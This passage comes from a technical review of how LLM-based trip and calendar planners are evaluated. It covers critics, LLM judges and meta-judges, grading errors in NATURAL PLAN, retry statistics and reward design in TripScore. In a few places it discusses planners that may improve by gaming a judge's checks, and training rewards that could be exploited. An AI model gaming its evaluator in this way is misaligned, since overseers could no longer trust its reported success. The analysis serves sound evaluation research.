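3. If any critic objects, the model receives the objection and tries again.
4. The process ends when every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

In the museum example, one critic could check opening hours, another the ticket time and a third the transfers. The transfer critic would look up the journey and reject lunch at 12:15. The model could then propose a later time.

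The guarantee comes entirely from the critics. If each critic is sound for its own constraints, an accepted plan meets every constraint the critics cover, however unreliable the model is. Without a transfer critic, the lunch at 12:15 would satisfy the other two critics and pass. Asking the planner to be careful about transfers might make this error rarer, but the guarantee would still not cover it.

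The critics also do not guarantee that the model will find a plan. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved at most 10% of problems in 15 rounds with a sound critic, because it rarely proposed a valid plan.

It is less clear how much detail a critic should give. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of detail makes little difference, and on graph colouring GPT-4 did about as well when told only that its answer was wrong. But on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. A schedule critic has already calculated the conflict, so it might as well report it.

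A model judge can serve as one of the critics, for example to assess whether a day suits small children. The system then can't guarantee that the plan meets that part of the request.

### Where rules run out

Judges are most useful when a rule is impractical to write in code or there is no database to check the plan against. A traveller may ask for somewhere "nice" for a birthday, or leave out a preference that a good assistant would have asked about. Facts on the open web are also hard to check with fixed code because each site presents them differently.

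#### Checking facts on the web

One version of ATLAS plans trips with live web searches instead of TravelPlanner's database. Because a program can't look up each hotel in a fixed list, Choi and colleagues used a second judge, with its own search tool, to check whether every travel detail in the final plan exists on the web. The "no hallucination rate" is the share of plans in which this judge found no invented details.

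After each plan, the system received a list of violations and tried again:

| System | First plan | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 76.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| ReAct | 76.2% | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| Single agent | 65.0% | 62.2% | 65.6% |

This is a sensible use of a judge, but the paper reports no comparison with human checks. The judge and the planner also use the same underlying model, so they may misread a page in the same way. In the example conversation, the feedback included a complaint about an invented hotel. If that complaint came from the judge, part of the rise to 92.2% may come from revising plans to pass the judge's checks. The other systems also received feedback but did not improve, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

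A place can exist and still be closed or fully booked, and confirming that it exists doesn't confirm its prices. When a restaurant page gives no price, under the search prompt the model "MUST determine the average cost as a specific number", based on clues such as dollar signs and the local cost of living. The budget check then treats this estimate as if it were a listed price.

#### TravelBench's judge and meta-judge

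*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TravelBench, which has 1,100 real requests from users of the Chinese map service Amap. Many ask for something other than an itinerary, such as places along a route or a comparison of options, and 500 of the tasks require the assistant to ask follow-up questions. The researchers considered fixed rules unreliable for such varied conversations.

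They used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. It reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and gives a score from 1 to 5 for each of these qualities:

- planning and use of tools
- accurate use of the information found
- presentation
- interaction with the user, where the task allows follow-up questions.

The same model then acts as a meta-judge, meaning a judge that reviews another judge's verdict. It looks for scores that are too high and gives its own mark from 1 to 5, where 5 leaves the score unchanged. A program separately counts tool calls with errors, such as a missing field. The final score for a conversation is:

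score = (r − 1) / 4 × m / 5 × (1 − e)

Here r is the judge's average score, m is the meta-judge's mark and e is the share of tool calls with errors. For example, if r is 4.5, m is 3 and e is 0.1, the score is 0.875 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 47%.

Cheng and colleagues tested the judge more thoroughly than ATLAS's judges were tested. Scoring the same conversations repeatedly changed a model's overall score by only a few hundredths of a point out of 100. They acknowledge that this shows consistency, not correctness, so they also had three people score 100 conversations. The judge's scores differed from each person's by an average of 0.52 points, while the three people's scores differed from their median by an average of 0.48.

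This result is better for the judge than it first appears. The median of any three scores has the smallest possible average distance from them, which here is 0.48, so no judge could have done better than that. The judge was therefore close to the human consensus, but the people differed from one another by an average of 0.96 points on a five-point scale, exactly twice that minimum.

The evidence for the meta-judge is weaker. According to the text, it lowered the scores of 50 out of 1,500 conversations, but the accompanying table lists 39 out of 1,489. The researchers inspected the 50 cases and agreed that the first judge had missed errors, mostly invented information. They don't report inspecting the conversations whose scores the meta-judge didn't change, so we can't tell how many errors both judges missed.

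An average score can also hide a serious error. In one conversation, a user wanted a driving route from Foshan to Dali, and the assistant assumed the trip would start that day instead of asking. The judge identified this invented value and gave 3 out of 5 for both planning and interaction. If the other two qualities received full marks, the conversation would still earn 75% before any penalties. This is a bigger problem when a judged score helps train the planner, as in TripScore.

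### Whether a judge can certify a plan

Judges can't guarantee that a plan is feasible, which is a common objection to using them. A judge's approval is at best evidence, and its strength depends on how often the judge approves invalid plans. Neither ATLAS nor TravelBench reports this false-accept rate for feasibility, and close agreement with human scores can't replace it.

But a set of rules can't certify a whole plan either if one rule is missing, and a judge may detect the errors that rule would have caught. In the support-desk test, the step-checking judge detected all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, while the eight rules detected none of them.

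Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring the tools to appear in a fixed order. This rule also caught all 50, but on a separate set of runs by a real agent, it rejected 27 of the 47 that the original rules had passed. The judge rejected only 4 of those 47, which suggests that it coped better with harmless variations. However, it caught only 6 of the 13 runs in which the real agent had gone wrong, a much smaller share than it had caught of the planted errors.

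When a program can check a transfer between two known places, there is little reason to use a judge. A judge is more useful for deciding whether a plan meets a vague request, or for finding the relevant figure on an unfamiliar web page for a program to use.

*GroupTravelBench* divides the work similarly. It evaluates the resulting plans with rules and uses a judge, calibrated by a meta-judge, only to assess the quality of the process. Fewer than 12% of any model's plans were valid under the rules.

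## Correct plans that are marked wrong

A checker can also fail a plan that the traveller could have followed. In the museum example, a plan with lunch at 13:00 is valid, but a checker that compares it with a stored plan will fail it if the stored lunch time is 12:30.

False rejects like this one have four common causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The checker stores one answer where several are valid | It holds a lunch at 12:30 and fails a lunch at 13:00 |
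| The request leaves out a rule | The checker wants the earliest possible lunch, but the traveller asked only for lunch before the train |
| The checker treats a boundary differently | It wants more than 30 minutes between museum and lunch, so it fails a lunch at exactly 12:30 |
| The answer reader misses the answer | The plan says "lunch at one o'clock", but the reader looks only for times such as 13:00 |

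Grading against a single stored answer can reject many correct plans. For example, if a planner chose evenly among the four valid quarter-hour times from 12:30 to 13:15, a grader that accepted only 12:30 would reject three-quarters of its correct plans.

### How NATURAL PLAN makes its tasks

The best-documented case is *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,600 tasks generated by a program. The prompts contain all the necessary data, so models need no tools.

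- Trip planning (1,600 tasks). The program picks 3 to 10 of the 48 most visited cities in Europe and a stay of 2 to 7 days for each. It adds direct flights from Google Flights and ties some cities to particular days, for example for a conference. The model has to put the cities in a workable order.
- Meeting planning (1,000 tasks). The program picks friends, places and hours of availability at random and takes driving times from Google Maps. The model has to meet as many friends as possible in a day.
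- Calendar scheduling (1,000 tasks). The program fills people's calendars with random meetings. The model has to find a free half hour or hour, either for two to seven people on one day or for two people over one to five days.

Zheng and colleagues wanted each task to have one correct answer. They added constraints to the trip tasks until only one itinerary remained. For calendar tasks, they added a request for the earliest slot or a period to avoid. They do not claim that each meeting-planning task has only one correct answer.

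### How researchers score the three tasks

The paper describes one method for all three tasks. A program uses text patterns to extract dates, places and times, and a plan passes only if every item equals the one in the stored plan.

Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, a study of systems in which several agents work together, give exact formulas, and their meeting score works differently:

| Task | A plan passes if |
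|---|---|
| Trip | Its cities and lengths of stay match the stored plan, in order |
| Calendar | Its day, start time and end time match the stored slot |
| Meeting | It contains as many valid meetings as the stored plan |

For meetings, the program follows the plan step by step. It checks journeys, waits, availability and stated times, and stops at the first error. It takes only the number of meetings from the stored plan.

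An example from the NATURAL PLAN paper shows why this matters. A visitor arrives in San Francisco at 9:00 and wants to see three friends:

- John is at Nob Hill until 11:00, for at least 75 minutes.
- Joseph is at Alamo Square from 16:15 to 18:30, for at least 105 minutes.
- Andrew is at Haight-Ashbury from 16:30 to 18:15, for at least 30 minutes.

The schedule can't fit both Joseph and Andrew, even with no travel time between them, so two meetings is the maximum. The stored plan has John at 9:10 and Joseph at 16:15. Meeting Joseph at 16:30 would work just as well, and so would meeting Andrew instead of Joseph. Exact match marks both alternatives wrong, while Ge and Guo's scorer accepts them.

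Ge and Guo say that their trip scorer follows NATURAL PLAN's own parser, but they don't say this about their meeting scorer, so it is unclear which rule produced the original meeting scores.

### One stored slot, several free ones

The paper's example calendar task has several correct answers. Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day. Patrick is free for an hour at 9:30 and for half an hour at 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The prompt's wording is "a time that works", with no requirement that it be the earliest.

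Even if we count only start times on the hour or half hour, six work: 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The stored answer is 9:30.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) examined all 1,000 calendar problems. A program rebuilt each problem from its text, and two first-fit solvers then tried times in order and stopped at the first that worked. Both solvers returned the published slot in 934 problems.

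This is good evidence that the stored slot is valid and the earliest available in those 934 problems. It does not show that each request asked for the earliest slot, because a first-fit solver would also return 9:30 for Harold and Patrick. The other 66 problems, which Hou and Tang left out, are not proven errors. For example, the program may have parsed a sentence incorrectly.

They then deleted any request for the earliest slot and kept every other preference. After that change, 193 problems had two to six valid start times. Others may have had more than six, so at least 193 problems had more than one correct answer.

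Hou and Tang used 72 of these problems to test which of the valid times models tend to choose. They told six open-weight models that more than one time might work, asked for just one, and collected 32 answers per problem from each model. Five of the models favoured the earliest valid time. Gemma 4 chose it 54 percentage points more often than it would have by picking evenly among the valid times, but Qwen3-1.7B chose it 23 points less often.

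With this mix of problems, an even choice would pick the earliest slot in about a third of cases. A checker that stored only the earliest slot would pass roughly 87% of Gemma 4's answers and 10% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Some of Qwen3-1.7B's failures would be deserved, since these percentages include invalid answers. But part of the gap would come from a habit of picking later slots, which the request did not rule out.

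The trip prompts contain a clue to the stored answer. Each two-way flight is written with the cities in the order they appear in the stored itinerary, as in "Helsinki and Barcelona" for a trip that starts in Helsinki. Hou and Tang removed a constraint from 48 trips so that several itineraries became valid. All three models tested matched the stored itinerary 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the city pairs kept their original order than when the order was random.

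### Rules that the request leaves out

One trip in the NATURAL PLAN paper lasts eight days. The traveller wants four days in Berlin, with a conference there from day 1 to day 4, then three days each in Munich and Dubrovnik. Direct flights connect Berlin with Munich and Munich with Dubrovnik.

The stays add up to ten days, which is two too many. They fit in the stored answer because each flight day counts twice, once in the city the traveller leaves and once in the city where they arrive.

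| Counting rule | Berlin | Munich | Dubrovnik | Length of trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flight day counts in both cities | Days 1–4 | Days 4–6 | Days 6–8 | 8 days |
| Each day counts in one city | Days 1–4 | Days 5–7 | Days 8–10 | 10 days |

Under the first rule, a trip to n cities lasts n − 1 days less than the sum of the stays. Here the stays in three cities add up to 10 days, so the trip lasts 10 − 2 = 8 days. The request omits this rule, so someone who counts each day once could reasonably reply that the trip is impossible, and would score zero.

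When the required stays add up to more days than the trip, a planner can infer that they may overlap. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts by gpt-oss-20b at an 18-day trip whose stays add up to 23 days. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning early and asked for an itinerary. In one attempt, the model had noticed the surplus and guessed that stays might overlap, and its itinerary met every constraint. In the other, it had treated a shared day as a conflict, and its itinerary met none.

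The rule can also mislead a model judge. Zheng and colleagues asked models to look for errors in proposed itineraries, including a 14-day trip with five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence. The itinerary was correct because each flight day counted toward both cities. GPT-4 objected that the stays were too long for the trip and cut a day from both Helsinki and Florence, so the plan no longer met the request.

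Hou and Tang found that no model produced a valid itinerary from the trip prompts as written. They rewrote the prompts to state every rule that the scorer enforces:

- The trip runs from day 1 to the last day.
- The traveller visits each city once, for the stated number of days.
- Consecutive stays share the flight day.
- The traveller takes only the listed direct flights, in the stated directions.
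- The stay covers the whole period of any event in that city.

The last rule is easy to miss because a traveller who wants to meet a friend in Florence "between day 9 and day 14" would normally need to be there on only one of those days.

When the prompts stated the rules, 89% of gpt-oss-120b's itineraries and 58% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's were valid. But in a pilot with these prompts, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo still produced valid itineraries less than 4% of the time, mostly because they left out or repeated cities.

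Models in the 2024 tests had more help because each prompt included five solved trips that showed the shared flight days. A model can learn a rule from examples, but its score then also depends on whether it inferred the rule.

### When one meeting ends as another starts

In another calendar example in the NATURAL PLAN paper, the task is to find the earliest half hour between 9:00 and 17:00 on Monday when Gerald and Melissa are both free.

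| Person | Busy |
|---|---|
| Gerald | 10:30–11:00, 12:00–14:00, 14:30–15:00 |
| Melissa | 9:00–9:30, 10:00–11:00, 12:30–16:00 |

The earliest slot appears to be 9:30 to 10:00. It starts at the moment one of Melissa's meetings ends, and it ends at the moment her next one starts. Ge and Guo's prompts spell out the usual convention, under which a slot clashes with a busy period only if both of these are true:

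- slot start < busy end
- slot end > busy start

Melissa's first meeting fails the first condition, because 9:30 is not earlier than 9:30. Her second fails the second condition, because 10:00 is not later than 10:00. The slot is therefore free.

If a programmer writes ≤ and ≥ instead, the checker treats events that merely touch as clashing. It rejects 9:30, 11:00, 11:30 and 16:00 because each of those slots touches a meeting. The earliest start it accepts on the hour or half hour is 16:30, seven hours after 9:30.

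Some people need a gap between meetings, perhaps to walk to another room. The request should then state how long the gap must be, since the planner can't infer it from the calendar.

The same mistake affects the museum example. A checker that requires lunch to start strictly after 12:30 rejects a 12:30 lunch, which is the earliest valid one. A solver told to find the earliest lunch always returns 12:30, so this checker would reject all of its plans.

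### Correct answers that the reader misses

NATURAL PLAN's answer reader finds flights by looking for a day number followed by "from" and a city, then "to" and a city. Zheng and colleagues relied on the solved examples to make models write this way. If a correct itinerary instead lists "Helsinki → Barcelona" in a table, the reader finds no flight.

Models don't always follow a required format. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* when they tested OpenAI's o1-preview on block-stacking puzzles, so they had GPT-4o-mini translate its plans into a formal language before checking them. This can keep correct plans from being marked wrong for their format, but the second model may make copying errors.

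Hou and Tang measured how much the choice of reader can affect results, using logic puzzles instead of schedules. Their first reader rejected many answers because of their layout or the spelling of a value. About a third of the answers it marked invalid were complete once the researchers allowed for different spellings. A second reader, which also handled other layouts, raised the share of valid answers by 8 to 22 percentage points in most conditions.

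The first reader also produced a false finding in an experiment on instructing models to search for a solution in a particular order. With the first reader, the instruction appeared to reduce Qwen3-1.7B's share of valid answers by more than 60 percentage points and OLMo's by more than 25. With the second, neither share changed by as much as half a point. The instruction had changed how the models wrote their answers, and the first reader couldn't read many of them.

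The second reader also made mistakes. In a check of 300 responses, it agreed with a manual reading on 282, and 13 of the 18 disagreements were answers it had missed. The sample had a disproportionate share of responses that the two readers had interpreted differently, so these figures don't give its overall accuracy. Hou and Tang chose this reader after looking at the responses, so they treat the conclusions that changed as less secure.

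### The case for unique answers

Zheng and colleagues say that having one solution "makes the evaluation of the predictions straightforward". In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) also present the trip tasks' unique answers as a difference from TravelPlanner.

This is a good argument when only one valid plan exists. If the reader also works, comparing plans with that one produces no false accepts or false rejects. It also removes the need to write a rule for each constraint, so nobody can forget one, as happened with timing in TravelPlanner.

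Zheng and colleagues inspected ten of GPT-4o's failed itineraries and found that all ten broke a constraint on flights or dates, which is some evidence that the failures on trips were real. But the sample is small and comes from one model that scored only 3.7% on trips, so some correct plans from stronger models may still have been marked wrong.

A calendar problem can also have only one correct answer when the user asks for the earliest slot. If 9:30 is free, for example, 10:00 is wrong. But the request has to include that preference, and the one for Harold and Patrick doesn't.

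Designers also need to check that the added constraints leave only one solution, since for some tasks they may not. When Hou and Tang prepared their trips, they excluded any whose stored itinerary was not the only solution, but they do not report how many they excluded.

A grader can instead check every constraint and accept any plan that meets them all, as Amonkar and colleagues did when they rescored NATURAL PLAN tasks. For a calendar task, a program can compare the proposed slot with each busy period, the working hours, the required length and any stated preferences. If the user wants the earliest time, the program can also check that no earlier slot works.

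Listing every valid slot in the calendar task takes little computing. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) left the task out of their experiments in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* because a program can solve it by trying every possibility. The same program could list all the valid slots, and a checker could accept any slot on the list. Grading would still be a simple comparison of answers, but it would not penalise a correct choice.

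Larger tasks may have too many valid plans to list, so the checker needs a rule for each constraint. If the designer omits a rule, the checker can pass invalid plans. That risk seems worth taking for tasks like planning an ordinary day out, because the designer can add a missing rule, while a single stored answer can't represent all the good plans.

### NATURAL PLAN scores and what they count

Published scores on NATURAL PLAN use at least four definitions of success. Lee and colleagues checked each meeting plan against the constraints with a program. Their system, Mind Evolution, has a model write and revise up to 800 candidate plans using feedback from that program. Zhang and colleagues replaced exact match on trips with the average share of constraints met. Wizwand's leaderboard *Meeting Planning on Natural Plan* lists newer results but does not give the scoring method.

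| Source | Model or system | Task | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Trip | 34.8% | Matches with the stored plan |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Calendar | 48.9% | Matches with the stored slot |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Meeting | 47.0% | Matches with the stored plan, according to the paper |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, one attempt | Meeting | 20.8% | Plans that pass the constraint checker |
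| Lee and colleagues | Mind Evolution with Gemini 1.5 Flash, then Pro | Meeting | 98.4% | Plans that pass the constraint checker |
| Wizwand | GPT-5 | Meeting | 77.5% to 80.6% | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Grok-3 | Trip | 74.7% | Average share of constraints met |
| Ge and Guo | Several agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | All three | 56.8% | Stored answers for trips and calendars, number of valid meetings for meetings |
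| Hou and Tang | gpt-oss-120b | Trip, 48 altered tasks | 89% | Itineraries that meet every stated rule |

The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and the scores should not be used to rank them. An itinerary that breaks one constraint still earns credit for the others, so Grok-3's 74.7%, for example, is not a feasibility rate.

Partial credit can also depend on the stored answer. Ge and Guo's system scored 80.7% with partial credit and 56.8% without it. For trips, partial credit is the share of days on which the plan and the stored itinerary place the traveller in the same city. A valid itinerary that visits the cities in another order could therefore score worse than an invalid one that copies most of the stored order.

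Zheng and colleagues may have accepted any valid meeting plan, as Ge and Guo do. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 23.9% on meetings in the 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues and 20.8% in the tests by Lee and colleagues, whose checker accepts any valid plan. Requiring an exact match would probably have made the 2024 score much lower. But the two tests used different prompts, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

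## What checker errors do to scores, repeated attempts and training

False accepts push a planner's reported success rate up, and false rejects push it down. The reported pass rate r depends on three quantities:

- p is the true share of plans that are valid.
- a is the share of valid plans that the checker accepts, or 1 minus the false-reject rate.
- f is the false-accept rate, the share of invalid plans that the checker accepts.

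Valid plans that pass make up a·p of the total, and invalid plans that pass make up f·(1 − p). Adding them gives:

r = a·p + f·(1 − p)

The share of accepted plans that are valid is a·p / r.

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, with p = 0.10, a = 0.95 and f = 0.20.

| | Plans | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 | 95 |
| Invalid | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 |

The reported rate is 27.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 95 of the 275 accepted plans are valid, or about 35%.

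The same checker distorts a better planner's score much less. If 800 of the 1,000 plans were valid, it would wrongly reject 40 and wrongly accept 40, so the reported rate would be correct at 80%. If more than 80% were valid, it would understate the planner's success rate.

### Correcting a reported rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (a − f)

In the example, this is (0.275 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.10. The correction works only under certain conditions:

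- a must be greater than f. If they are equal, the checker passes the same share of plans however good the planner is, so r contains no information about p.
- a and f must apply to the plans in question. GPT-4's false-accept rate as a judge varied widely from one kind of puzzle to another, so a figure borrowed from another task may be far off.
- r should lie between f and a. Otherwise the formula gives a rate below 0% or above 100%, because of chance or a wrong value for a or f.

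Dividing by a − f magnifies any error in r. With 200 tasks, a reported rate of 27.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The margin on the corrected rate is about 8 points, which is large for an estimate of 10%.

When few plans are valid, an error in f changes the estimate much more than an error in a. Using 0.25 for f instead of 0.20 would lower the estimate from 10% to 3.6%. Using 0.90 for a instead of 0.95 would raise it only to 10.7%.

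The correction is useless when the checker is weak. If a is 0.60 and f is 0.50, each percentage point of error in r moves the estimate by 10 points, and the margin of error on 200 tasks would be about plus or minus 70 points.

### How two planners can swap places

If the same a and f apply to two planners, and a is greater than f, the better planner still gets the higher score. The checker's errors narrow the gap between their scores, by a quarter in the example above.

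The ranking can reverse when the planners make different kinds of mistake. Suppose a checker tests budgets perfectly but has no rule for transfers.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 40% | 60% |
| Plans whose only fault is a transfer | 50% | 10% |
| Plans over budget | 10% | 30% |
| Reported pass rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-accept rate | 83% | 25% |

Planner B is better, but planner A scores 20 points higher. Testing more tasks would make the wrong ranking look more certain. Correcting each planner's score with its own false-accept rate restores the right order, but using one shared rate does not.

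False-accept rates vary this much in practice. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on programming problems, using a small set of tests as the checker and a larger set as the truth. The false-accept rate rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Anyone who replaces the planner should therefore measure f again.

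Rankings of travel planners also depend on which checks the score includes. The full score in *TripScore* combines rules with ratings from a language model. For free-form requests, ranking the systems by the rules alone gave an order almost unrelated to the full ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.07 (1 would mean the same order). This comparison covered only plans that had passed the feasibility checks, so it concerns quality more than validity.

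### Trying again until a plan passes

Many systems ask for another plan when the checker rejects the first. If every attempt is independent and every task equally hard, the chance that at least one of N plans passes is 1 − (1 − r)^N. An accepted plan is still valid with probability a·p / r, so the share of tasks that end with a valid plan is:

(a·p / r) × (1 − (1 − r)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers, and stopping at the first accepted answer gives the same result. These are the figures for p = 0.10, a = 0.95 and f = 0.20:

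| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted plan | Tasks with a valid accepted plan | Tasks with an invalid accepted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 21.4% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 34.5% | 65.5% |

Retrying produces more valid plans, but the accepted plans are no more reliable after ten attempts than after one. In every row, about 35% of accepted plans are valid. A company that reported the 96% as its success rate would be counting invalid plans as successes in nearly two tasks out of three.

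Improving the checker helps more than adding attempts. If f were 5% instead of 20%, ten attempts would give a valid plan on 53% of tasks. A perfect checker would raise this to 65%, and no task would end with an invalid plan.

Independence is a strong assumption. A planner may write nearly the same plan each time, and a checker with no transfer rule will miss the same transfer error each time. More attempts then add little.

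#### When some tasks are harder than others

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which changes the result even if the attempts at each task are independent. Suppose that for one task in ten, 64% of plans are valid, and for the rest, 4% are. The average is still 10%, and the checker is unchanged.

| | Accepted plan after 1 attempt | Share of those valid | Accepted plan after 10 attempts | Share of those valid |
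|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally hard | 27.5% | 34.5% | 96.0% | 34.5% |
| One easy task in ten | 27.5% | 34.5% | 93.4% | 24.3% |

Accepted plans now get worse with more attempts, because easy tasks pass early and most later passes are false accepts on hard tasks.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and used its original tests as the checker. They then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests to see which were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

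They also found that some weaker models could never catch up with GPT-4o by retrying. Retrying can raise a weak model's success rate only as far as the share of its accepted programs that are correct. If that share is below a strong model's success rate on a single attempt, no number of attempts will be enough to catch up.

Weak models had more wrong programs among those accepted, which is consistent with Iyengar's finding that strong models have higher false-accept rates. Suppose a weak planner has p = 5% and f = 3%, a strong one has p = 90% and f = 30%, and the checker never rejects a valid plan. About 36% of the weak planner's accepted plans are invalid, compared with 3% of the strong planner's, because the strong planner produces far fewer invalid plans.

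In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap between automatic and manual grading that persisted at every number of attempts. False positives were more common on harder problems.

Hard problems also limit what repeated attempts can achieve, even with a perfect checker. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at problems in a mathematics test succeeded 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar used the model's success rate on each problem to calculate that ten attempts would solve only 61%. The model almost always failed on 44 of the 128 problems. A second model often failed on the same ones, so switching models would help less than expected.

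#### When to stop trying

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a bad plan does. If a valid plan has a value of 1, an invalid plan that passes has a value of −c, and no plan has a value of 0, then returning accepted plans is worthwhile only if a·p is greater than c·f·(1 − p). In the example with equally hard tasks, c would have to be below 0.095 / 0.18, or about 0.53. A missed train could easily do a traveller more harm than that, in which case it would be better to return no plan.

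When tasks differ in difficulty, it may be best to try a few times and stop. In the example with one easy task in ten and a penalty of 0.4, one attempt is worthwhile on average, but ten attempts do more harm than good.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this with penalties of up to 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computing, and at high enough penalties it was zero. But the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some families of models than for others, and they could not explain why. Someone building a travel planner would need to measure the best number of attempts for their own system.

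#### Stricter checks and extra votes

Developers can often choose how strict a checker is, and Iyengar's results for software repairs suggest that the choice should depend on the number of attempts. With one attempt, filtering repairs through a language-model checker cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. With two attempts, a lenient checker worked best, and with four or more, a stricter one did.

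Asking several judges to vote helps only if they make different mistakes. In a mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, however, nine votes raised the success rate with 64 attempts by 4.8 points.

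### Repairing a plan with the checker's own rules

A system can also use the checker's findings to change the plan directly. Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem (2025), in *Iti-Validator*, did this for flight itineraries. They asked three models for trips to four, five or six cities, with 100 itineraries for each combination. Their program looked up flight durations and applied four rules:

- The traveller cannot be in two cities at once.
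- The time between cities must be at least the flight duration plus four hours for airport procedures.
- It must be no more than twice that minimum.
- Each stay must last at least two days.

The table shows the share of itineraries that broke at least one rule before any repair. All three models are now old.

| Model | 4 cities | 5 cities | 6 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48% | 68% | 76% |
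| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures probably overstate how many trips were impossible. The prompt specified a gap of exactly the flight time plus one hour, while the validator required at least the flight time plus four hours. For a seven-hour flight, a model that followed the prompt would allow eight hours and fail, because the validator required eleven. Llama 2 mostly failed because its gaps were too long, such as five days for a flight from Paris to Tokyo. That wastes time, but a traveller could still catch the flight.

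Gadbail and colleagues first told the models what was wrong and asked for a new itinerary, up to three times. Many itineraries stayed invalid because the models fixed some problems but left or introduced others. The researchers then used a program to adjust the times. If a journey was too short, the program set the arrival to the departure time plus the required minimum journey time. It also shortened journeys that were too long, extended short stays and shifted later events where necessary.

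After these repairs, no itinerary broke the rules. This shows that the repair program works as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the trips are possible, since the same rules defined both the repair and the test. An itinerary can satisfy them and still fail in other ways:

- There may be no flight at the chosen time. The program uses durations, not timetables. When the researchers asked models to name real flights, the models suggested some that did not exist.
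- The route may have no data. If repeated lookups fail, the program continues without that flight duration.
- The trip may run past its last permitted date. One of the prompts sets a range of dates, but none of the four rules tests it.

The published example of a repair moves the arrival in Frankfurt from the evening of 8 June to the morning of 10 June, so a traveller with a meeting there on the 9th would miss it. It also allows five hours from Frankfurt to Cairo. After the four-hour buffer, that leaves one hour for a flight of nearly 3,000 km, so the example does not seem to follow the validator's rule.

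An independent test would compare the repaired trips with airline timetables and the traveller's original request.

The same caution applies to LLM-Modulo, in which a model revises its plan until it passes outside checks. In *TripScore*, LLM-Modulo raised GPT-5.4's average score on free-form requests from 1.81 to 3.13, the highest of any method. But the feedback came from the rule-based part of the same evaluator that produced the score.

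### Using the checker's verdict as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several plans for a request, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely. A false accept therefore inflates a score and also rewards the model for an invalid plan.

#### TripScore's reward

The researchers behind *TripScore*, most of them at the travel company Trip.com, designed a reward for this purpose. It depends first on whether a plan is feasible:

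| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails a format check, for example by inventing a hotel | −3 |
| Passes the format checks but fails a commonsense check, such as opening hours | 0 |
| Passes both | 2 + w₃ × general quality + w₄ × fit with the user's preferences |

Both quality scores run from 0 to 1. The weights w₃ and w₄ are 1.0 and 0.1 for simple requests, and 1.0 and 1.4 for free-form ones. A plan that fails a check therefore cannot outscore one that passes, even if its quality scores are higher.

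The researchers set the weights using judgments from 203 travel experts on 1,468 pairs of plans, with three experts judging each pair. The score agreed with the majority of experts on 60.29% of pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 71.69%. The best language model that compared plans directly reached 60.09%, so the score's advantage is small, though it has the practical benefit of rating each plan separately.

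The experts saw only pairs in which both plans had passed the feasibility checks, so their choices give little evidence of how many invalid plans the checks let through and no evidence of how many valid plans the checks rejected. Experts could answer that neither plan was satisfactory, but the researchers left out pairs where no plan won a majority.

#### TripScore's training results

Training had two main stages. Qwen3-14B first learned to imitate GPT-5.4 plans that had passed the checks. It then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares each plan's reward with the average for the same request. The reward used only the rules, because the researchers feared that the model would learn to exploit a language-model judge.

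The next table combines the two published pass rates into the share of plans that passed every feasibility check.

| Model | Simple requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained on the task | 35.4% | 34.7% |
| After imitation | 77.3% | 65.3% |
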